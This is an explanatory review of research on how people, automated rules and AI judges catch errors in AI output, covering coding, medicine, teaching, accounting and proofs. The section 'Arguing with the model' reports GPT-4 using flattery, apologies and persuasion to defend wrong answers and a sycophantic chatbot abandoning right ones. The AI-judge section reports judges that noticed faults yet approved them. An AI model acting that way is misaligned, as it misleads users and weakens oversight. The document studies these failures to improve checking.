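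Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience as a developer, expertise in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. However, each person judged only ten assertions, which made individual scores imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

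One of the most deceptive assertions tested a function that returns the items two lists share, listing each once. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return a single 1. The assertion wrongly required two, because it kept the duplicate from the first list. It looked plausible and works on lists without duplicates. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

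In a follow-up, ten more developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those they worked through a specific case in which it would fail, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those were mistaken, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition didn't necessarily cause those mistakes, since people may resort to it when a problem is hard. But the comparison suggests that even a programmer's feeling that code "looks right" deserves little weight.

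Teachers did better in a study of AI ratings. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and explanations and said how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed from the originals by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the correct ones.

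| Checkers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors judging praise, with AI verdicts | 30% | 18% | 0.40 |
| Novices judging praise, with AI verdicts | 20% | 11% | 0.41 |
| Programmers judging AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Teachers judging AI scores for videos | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |

The professions can't be ranked by the last column because their tasks differ too much. The teachers formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's, and they were instructed to verify its scores and not copy them. Dong and colleagues also removed planted errors that viewers could spot only with knowledge from outside the video. The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of the four-point errors and 29% of the two-point ones. The study had no novices for comparison, so it can't show how much of the teachers' success came from teaching experience.

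The experts specialised in teaching, and their experience did not help them catch a biology error that the researchers had not planted. The narrator of a video on meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied in the first phase of the division. Cells actually copy their DNA before the division starts. The AI system flagged the mistake, but when the experts scored the videos alone, all 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't have the knowledge to judge it.

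### Noticing an error without acting on it

A check can fail even after someone has noticed the error. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI gave a planted false score and in 17% where its score was correct. These low rates are partly reassuring, because keeping one's own score is usually the right response to a false AI score. But anyone who saw only the final scores would learn little about which AI scores the experts had thought were wrong.

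The same problem is more worrying in medicine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, classified breast images and recommended what to do next. Some saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where residents classified the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI's wrong estimate. Residents chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

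The residents may have doubted their own reading, or they may have found it safer to go along with the machine. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study gave the second reason, saying they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for anything the program marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. More knowledge of scans wouldn't solve that problem, since they already had the knowledge and felt unable to act on it.

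### Where a check breaks down

Catch rates show how often people miss errors but not why. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people from receiving faulty work to signing it off. They gave 36 people aged 19 to 35 six short programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself when told what is needed.

In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, the code contained a defect that the check did not detect. Participants had to pass the check before they could hand in a task. According to their instructions, it covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

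The researchers obtained usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and sorted them by how far each participant's check had got.

| Stage of the check | Tasks that got this far | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant received code with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Did something beyond the automatic check | 65 | 6 relied on the automatic check alone |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 did only general checks; 2 fixed the defect without a targeted test |
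| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but misread it |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 tried but did not succeed |

With the two that participants fixed by another route, 28 of the 71 defects ended in a fix, or 39%.

Laziness explains little of this, since people did more than they had to in 92% of the tasks. More attempts failed at choosing what to check than at any other stage. In 23 tasks, people did something general, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its work. When participants tested a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect 26 times out of 40. If all 65 who did an extra check had chosen such a test and succeeded at the same rate, they would have fixed about 42 defects. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who thought of good tests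 were presumably also better at the later stages.

A billing task shows what made a test good. The agent had to write code that totals each customer's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The one mistake in the agent's code was that it ignored refunds as well.

Running the supplied example again doesn't reveal the defect, because the faulty code already gives the expected answer for it. Asking the agent to check its work might help, but doesn't direct it to refunds. Testing a cancelled charge is more thoughtful, since the instructions mention cancellations, but the code handles those correctly, so the test passes and misses the defect. If the participant instead enters an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 for the same customer, the total should be zero, but the faulty code returns $50.

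The general rule is simple to write down. Let *A*(*x*) be the answer that the AI's code gives for an input *x*, and *R*(*x*) the right answer. A test can reveal a defect only if

*A*(*x*) ≠ *R*(*x*)

and the person running it will notice only if they know *R*(*x*). Many inputs fail the first condition, which is why a long series of successful tests can mean very little. Equal amounts help with the second, because anyone can see that a charge and a full refund should cancel out. With a dozen charges and an odd-sized refund, the code would be just as wrong, but the participant would have to do the sum separately to notice. In the five tasks where people had revealing evidence and missed it, they had found a suitable *x* but did not see that the result was wrong.

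How easily people find the right input depends a lot on the defect. In the billing task, participants fixed nine of 12 defects, perhaps because everyone knows how a refund works. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only one participant in 12 fixed this. The mistake appears only with back-to-back classes, so someone could try two overlapping classes and then two classes an hour apart, get the right result both times, and reasonably conclude that the code worked.

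### Who got to the end

Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their figures amount to about two defects out of 12 and eight out of 14. The trend was only just statistically significant, and participants rated their own skill.

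People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents resolved no more defects than those who seldom did, and they were no more thorough. This supports treating experience with AI agents separately from professional experience, although 36 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

The result for Python skill seems to conflict with Kaufman and Murali's finding that expertise made no difference. Chance could explain the conflict, since both studies measured each person on only a few items. The tasks also differed. Kaufman and Murali's participants judged a single dense line of logic, while Dissanayake and colleagues' could run the code on their own inputs. Programming skill may help more when people can run tests than when they can only read the code.

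Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they had fixed.

It might be better to ask whether someone checked a piece of work more thoroughly than they usually do. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. Comparing ratings between people was less informative, since one person's 4 may be another's 3.

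Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so slower checking would not necessarily catch twice as many defects. When they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading the code or thinking about what might go wrong.

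After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks addressed a relevant risk (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised more of the defects (54%, up from 31%). They didn't check more often, since they did something extra in more than nine tasks out of ten in both rounds. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the results suggest that people can learn to aim their checks better within a single session, at least when someone shows them what they missed.

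Their vigilance may not last, however. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds, people who check a mostly reliable system will usually be less vigilant when an error appears, because nearly every answer they see before it will be right.

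### Arguing with the model

Instead of running a test, people can question the model's answer and see whether it changes. Professionals often do this, and it can make matters worse. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified how the model responded when consultants questioned its conclusions.

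GPT-4's replies defended its answer more intensely as consultants pushed harder, even when that answer was wrong. At the first challenge, it typically added statistics and other material to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. The replies presented calculations as evidence of careful work and described errors as minor.

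GPT-4 is old, and newer models may respond differently. Some have the opposite fault. In an experiment by Naveed and Fain, a sycophantic chatbot abandoned most of its right answers when a simulated user kept objecting. Together, the two studies suggest that a model under pressure may defend a wrong answer or give up a right one, and the user can't tell which is happening from the conversation alone.

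The consultants also faced a harder problem than the programmers. A recommendation to invest in a particular brand has no equivalent of the $50 refund, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. But it rests on smaller claims that can be checked, such as a brand's sales growth or profit margin. A consultant can get *R*(*x*) for these by calculating them from the company's figures, while asking GPT-4 again only produces another *A*(*x*). For this reason, the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

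### Knowing which test to run

Expertise, then, mainly helps a checker choose a good *x* and know *R*(*x*). Experts know where this kind of work tends to go wrong, so they can pick a case that would expose the fault, and they know what the result should be, so they can recognise a wrong one. This helps explain much of the evidence. Neuroradiologists could dismiss a false mark on a loop in a blood vessel because they knew what a normal loop looks like. People with teaching experience missed the mistake about DNA, probably because they didn't know when cells copy it. Daily use of AI agents did not help people find hidden defects, since it teaches them little about back-to-back classes or refunds.

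It also means that expertise is narrower than a job title suggests. A senior lawyer who asks a chatbot about a contract may know which clause to check, but be no better than anyone else at judging the chatbot's summary of the tax consequences. An employer who assigns an experienced person to check AI output needs to ask whether their experience covers the part most likely to be wrong.

Some checks need no expertise. A voter can confirm a polling date on the election office's website, because the website supplies *R*(*x*) and there is only one *x* to look up. In the billing task, a shop assistant who had never programmed might have thought to test a refund sooner than a skilled programmer who had never worked at a till. The shop assistant would have needed a programmer only to fix the code.

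Experts can also pass on some of this knowledge by writing down the cases worth testing and the correct result for each. Someone less experienced can then run the tests and recognise a failure. The list will cover only the faults its author thought of. Writing it also requires people who have maintained their own skills, which is a concern if relying on AI weakens those skills.

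## Which aids help people find errors?

For a checker who doesn't know what the right answer looks like, the most useful aids supply evidence from outside the answer, such as the document it is based on. A model's explanation of its answer can make a mistake more convincing, and a general warning gives the checker nothing to compare the answer with. Working out your own answer first can help, but it takes time and makes some people stick to their own mistakes.

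### The source or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in an experiment with 162 members of the US public. A language model had filled in a table of facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where each study took place and what it found. Participants judged whether each of the 15 entries was right. The researchers had made about 30% of the entries wrong by asking the model for plausible false answers. In one false entry, feeding predators had raised the breeding success of the capercaillie (a large grouse) by 35%, when the correct answer was 130% more chicks per hen.

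A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the entry, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Entries accepted | Judgements correct | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
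| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. For example, people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of entries and judged 80.8% correctly. Both figures include the right entries they accepted, so subtracting the first from the second gives the wrong entries they rejected minus the wrong entries they accepted, which is −5.7 points. Wrong entries made up 30% of the total. If *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong entries people rejected, then 30*c* − 30(1 − *c*) = −5.7, so *c* is about 40%.

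People caught few errors with the explanation partly because of how the researchers produced it. They told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it could argue for a wrong entry, although it sometimes pointed out the mistake instead. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer. Irons and colleagues also draw on older automation research, which suggests that people still have to make the decision when software only finds information, but tend to disengage when it also recommends a decision. Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs, but people with the explanation put more trust in the AI that had filled in the table (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article).

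The best aid also depended on the kind of entry. For single facts, such as a study's location, accuracy was similar with all three. For entries that combined several passages, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference may be due to chance. People accepted these entries more often with the explanation and less often with the paragraphs, perhaps because they prefer to reject an entry when they have too little text to confirm it. A keyword search based on the entry had picked the paragraphs, so a wrong entry may also have brought up the wrong part of the article.

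The groups were about equally good at telling right entries from wrong ones (*d*′ was 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation). The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept entries, which does more harm when many are wrong. If only 5% of the entries had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have misjudged about 5% of the table, compared with 10% for the article group and 16% for the paragraph group. But the higher catch rates of the other two groups matter more if someone rechecks the rejected entries.

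### Explanations that show their steps

Other experiments suggest that an explanation helps when checking it is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. Readers can easily check each step of a worked sum, but to check an explanation of what an article says, they still need the article.

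*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, 9.7 over the group with a list and 7.2 over the group with little or no explanation.

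The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong ones 25% of the time when the accompanying text was correct and 31% when it was not. Better advice explains at least part of the gain, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list.

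Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison leaves out cases in which the format might have mattered, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

The evidence against the list is stronger. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

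### Does the justification expose the error?

In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure what the radiology experiment was after. They define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell whether an answer is right. Raters judge each answer without its justification and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether raters had judged it correctly without the justification. They then average the raters' accuracy across the groups, giving each equal weight:

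*V* = ¼[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + (1 − *f*₁) + (1 − *f*₂)]

Here *c*₁ is the catch rate for errors that raters missed without the justification, and *c*₂ is the rate for errors they had spotted without it. *f*₁ is the false alarm rate for right answers they had doubted, and *f*₂ is the rate for those they had accepted. A rater who accepts everything catches no errors and raises no false alarms, which gives ¼(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. If a model is right 90% of the time, that rater would score 90% on plain accuracy.

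Most of the raters were small AI models, whose judgements agreed moderately with those of 19 students on 40 competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw no justification and 80.9% when they saw one, so justifications did not help people who could already work on the problems themselves.

More accurate models did not produce more verifiable answers. On all five tests, the most accurate of the seven models tended to rank near the bottom for verifiability, perhaps partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Post-training may also contribute. In one small model, training on preferred answers cut *c*₁ from 72% to 60% on primary-school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training polishes the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones.

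They then tried rewriting the justifications without changing the answers. Three methods changed only the style, by making the text more formal, numbering the steps or simplifying the language. A fourth, reflect-and-rephrase, compared the response with other responses to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. A fifth, oracle-rephrase, split the justification into separate claims, had a stronger model check each one, and marked the doubtful ones in the text. The table shows the average change in *V* across three models, multiplied by 100.

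| Rewriting method | Primary-school maths | Competition maths | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal | −2.6 | +1.7 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Numbered steps | −3.1 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Simpler language | −6.6 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +5.3 | +4.2 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +6.6 | +4.4 |

Comparing responses worked for mathematics, where a disagreement often reveals a calculation error. On common misconceptions, it lowered verifiability for two of the three models. A model can repeat the same popular falsehood every time, so consistent answers are weak evidence that it is right. Checking each claim worked better on misconceptions, but it depends on the stronger model being right.

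Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the answers a model was least confident about so that they sounded unsure. This usually raised *V* by less than 0.02, and making every answer sound unsure worked at least as well. The models' confidence was not a reliable enough guide to their mistakes for selective hedging to help.

### Labels, warnings and traffic lights

A label such as "AI-generated" gives even less information about a particular mistake. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but some sections were labelled as written by an AI tool. Other participants saw the same sections without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

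Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled. On the most demanding 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the jumps between points where their eyes rested were about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read in finer detail. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

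The more useful part of the label may have been the instruction supposedly given to the AI, which the researchers printed above the code. Fourteen participants said they used it in their review, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. The instruction described what the code should do, which a warning alone doesn't.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested three aids on 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and an implicit answer. According to Zhu and colleagues, such measures reduce over-reliance but do not make people better at deciding when to rely on a model.

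A signal that changes from case to case could do better, because it can direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a signal, posted in June 2026. It involved 72 doctors with AI training. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. (In the earlier trial of doctors with such training, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.)

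Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). The benefit is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to large.

According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendation, so only the other two raters are independent.

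Every doctor in the treatment group received both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The figure alone may have made doctors more careful, or the light may have produced the whole gain. Researchers would need two more groups to tell, one with only the figure and one with only the light. The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from catching errors.

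If the light is wrong, it can do harm. Suppose a doctor without a light catches 40% of errors. With a light, the same doctor catches 70% of the errors marked red but relaxes when there is no red and catches only 20% of the rest. If the light marks a share *s* of errors red, then

catch rate = 0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)

In an illustrative example, a warning light that flags 80% of errors raises the catch rate to 60%, while one that flags 30% lowers it to 35%. The break-even point is flagging 40% of errors. Any light that makes people less careful when it isn't red has a break-even point, though the figure will vary. A false red can also lead a doctor to reject good advice.

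The trial's conditions probably favoured the light in two ways. First, researchers had planted the errors, and GPT-5.1 may spot a planted error more easily than one it would make itself. Second, half the recommendations were wrong, which makes a red light more likely to be correct. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights are correct. If only 5% are wrong, that falls to about 30%, and doctors may start to ignore the light.

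### Answering first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The best-known form makes them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found, in an experiment with 199 people, that three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the designs that worked best also tended to annoy users.

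A recent test shows that answering before seeing the AI's verdict can both help and hurt. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. They had help from face-recognition software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants saw the software's verdict alongside the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with them.

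When people had committed to a right answer and the software gave a wrong one, they switched to the software's answer only about 16% of the time. But when they were wrong and the software was right, they kept their wrong answer about 41% of the time.

The alerts also missed any error that the participant had independently made too, which happened on about a quarter of the software's errors. Including these shared errors, participants caught about 62% of the software's errors when they answered first and 72% when they saw its verdict straight away. But they overruled fewer correct verdicts when they answered first, so overall accuracy was about the same (93.2% compared with 92.3%).

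The closest recent test with language models is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 US doctors. One group used a customised GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other group wrote their own assessment first, then gave it to the model along with the case and revised their answers. This second group scored 75% before seeing the model's advice and 82% after. The group that used the model from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%.

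However, doctors who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first also took longer (688 seconds a case compared with 631), and the gap widened to 92 seconds, a significant difference, when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the procedure. The researchers did not plant errors, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so doctors had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial therefore shows the drawbacks of answering first when the adviser is good, but doesn't show how well this approach protects people from bad advice.

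Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem with showing the model one's own answer. They had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that the assessment influenced this initial analysis. If so, GPT-4 agreed with doctors in part because it had seen their views.

Other forms of forcing involve asking people questions about the model's work. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel harder, but participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Combining the two exercises had no clear benefit and may have made matters worse.

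Forcing people to think about an AI's answer doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Making people pause helps only if they use the time to think and know enough to reach a better answer.

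### Choosing an aid

The experiment with news articles supports checking a document-based answer against the document before asking the model to defend it. A relevant passage is enough to check a single fact, but a summary or list has to be checked against the whole document, since a short extract may leave out something that contradicts it. The experiment did not test chatbot citations, so extending this result to them is an inference. Readers have to open the citations to benefit from them, and should search the source for the point in question as well as read the passage the chatbot picked out.

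When there is no document, a reader can reasonably ask for steps that are easier to check than the whole problem. For a calculation, asking the same question in several new chats may expose an error, because the answers may disagree. This is also an inference, because it extends the reflect-and-rephrase results from AI raters to people. For facts, repeated agreement is weak evidence, so the reader should look up the claims that matter most.

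People who know the subject can write down their own answer before they read the model's. They should probably keep it out of the prompt, given what happened in the doctors' trial. Both answers may be wrong even when they agree. When they differ, the face-matching results suggest checking one's own answer as carefully as the model's. This takes time, so it is best kept for decisions where a mistake would be serious. Someone with no idea of the answer will probably gain little from guessing first and should go straight to a source.

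An organisation that wants to add a warning light should first measure how many errors the light flags and how often it flags correct answers, at the error rate its staff will face. It should also test whether having the light makes staff catch fewer of the errors it misses, since staff who learn to trust the light could become worse at finding them. None of the experiments here measured this directly.

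## Can software or a second AI model do the checking instead?

Software can do a check without human help when someone can state exactly what requirements a right answer must meet. Few everyday questions allow this, so developers often have a second AI model judge the first one's work. These AI judges catch many errors when they have the evidence and a written standard to apply, but some reject nearly everything, and others approve mistakes that a person would reject. People still get some answers right that models get wrong, but the methods researchers have tried can't reliably identify them.

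### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs get the strongest automatic check. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. The kernel applies the same test regardless of how fluent the proof is or whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If it rejects a sound argument because a step lacks detail, the author fills in the step, so a false alarm only wastes time. A bug in the kernel could make it accept an invalid proof, but the program is short enough for experts to inspect.

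Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. When Lean divides natural numbers it rounds down, so 7/2 is 3 and "1/2 = 0" is a theorem. An author who states a claim about averages using natural numbers instead of fractions may get a valid proof of a different claim. An author might also include two assumptions that contradict each other, which would make any statement provable. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

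An AI proof from September 2026 shows why someone needs to read a theorem's statement carefully. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a proof that this can happen, and a computer has checked the proof. The theorem is about a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof counts as a solution, but it doesn't settle what happens without one. A separate AI-assisted proof settled that case in November. A proof checker can verify both theorems, but only mathematicians can judge how much the difference between them matters.

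### Rules and tests

Most work can't be proved right, but software can still check parts of it. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made copies with one wrong number in each. A program then checked 15 relationships that should hold, such as assets being equal to liabilities plus equity. It caught 53% of the errors and flagged none of the clean accounts. (Panda had made sure that the clean accounts satisfied these rules, so the second result says little about messier ones.)

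At the program's strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether it was caught. The program caught every mismatch between financial statements, because its rules covered those links, but only 14% of the inconsistencies between years. It could catch a 0.5% error in a number covered by a rule and miss a 20% error in a number that wasn't.

When expanded to 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. One of the new rules compared spending on equipment with all the cash used for investing, but the two match only if the accounts list nothing else under investing, such as the purchase of another company. A useful rule has to cover the error and also be true of correct work.

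Tests of computer code have the same limits, and faulty checking code may not run them at all. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, re-examined an earlier study of AI code reviewers and found that the checking code for one set of programming problems defined its tests but never ran them, so a wrong program could pass. Farrag audited the programs with better tests, but later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

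Even tests that people have screened can be too weak. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems, each with tests for the proposed code change, or patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests. But the stronger tests were sometimes too strict. The researchers rechecked 60 of the failed patches in their sample and judged eight to be correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail that the problem never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed because the test was broken.

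### AI judges with evidence in front of them

An AI judge can look for errors that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six judges on the work of AI agents that looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs and tests in a simulated hospital records system. She made 416 copies of 193 correct pieces of work, planted one fault in each copy, and also checked the copies with a rule-based program. The table shows the percentage of each kind of fault caught by the rules and by a majority of the judges.

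| Planted fault | Number | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
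| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the faults, because each caught faults the other missed. The rules didn't check whether an agent had chosen the right code, for example, but the judges caught every wrong code. For every kind of fault except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught every case, so the dozen or so faults that both missed must all have been misreported values.

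The 97% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, and each copy contained only one fault. She also counted work as correct only if it had passed the rules, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the rules raise false alarms.

The information the judges saw mattered more than how she instructed them. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct work and told it from faulty work no better than chance. When they also saw the agent's actions, the hospital records and the agent's reasoning, they flagged about 6% of the correct work. Most of the improvement came from the records. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges 18 percentage points worse at catching misreported values. Similarly, in the experiment with news articles, an AI's explanation made people more willing to accept wrong entries.

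Some judges also noticed an error and let it pass, as the radiology residents did. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called faulty work safe. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the records.

Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same faults. Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty work it flagged minus the share of matching correct work it flagged. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85. The one judge with extra medical training missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the others missed none. If only 1% of the work contained a fault, a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real fault.

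### When a judge flags everything

AI judges did much worse in Panda's experiment with company accounts. He gave 14 models a checklist of accounting relationships and asked whether each set of accounts contained an error. Nine of them flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean accounts. Most of the nine also caught every planted error, but only because they flagged nearly every set of accounts.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without flagging any of the 43 clean accounts. Its success was partly due to a flaw in the test. Some planted numbers had decimals, which stood out in accounts otherwise rounded to whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted numbers as well, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

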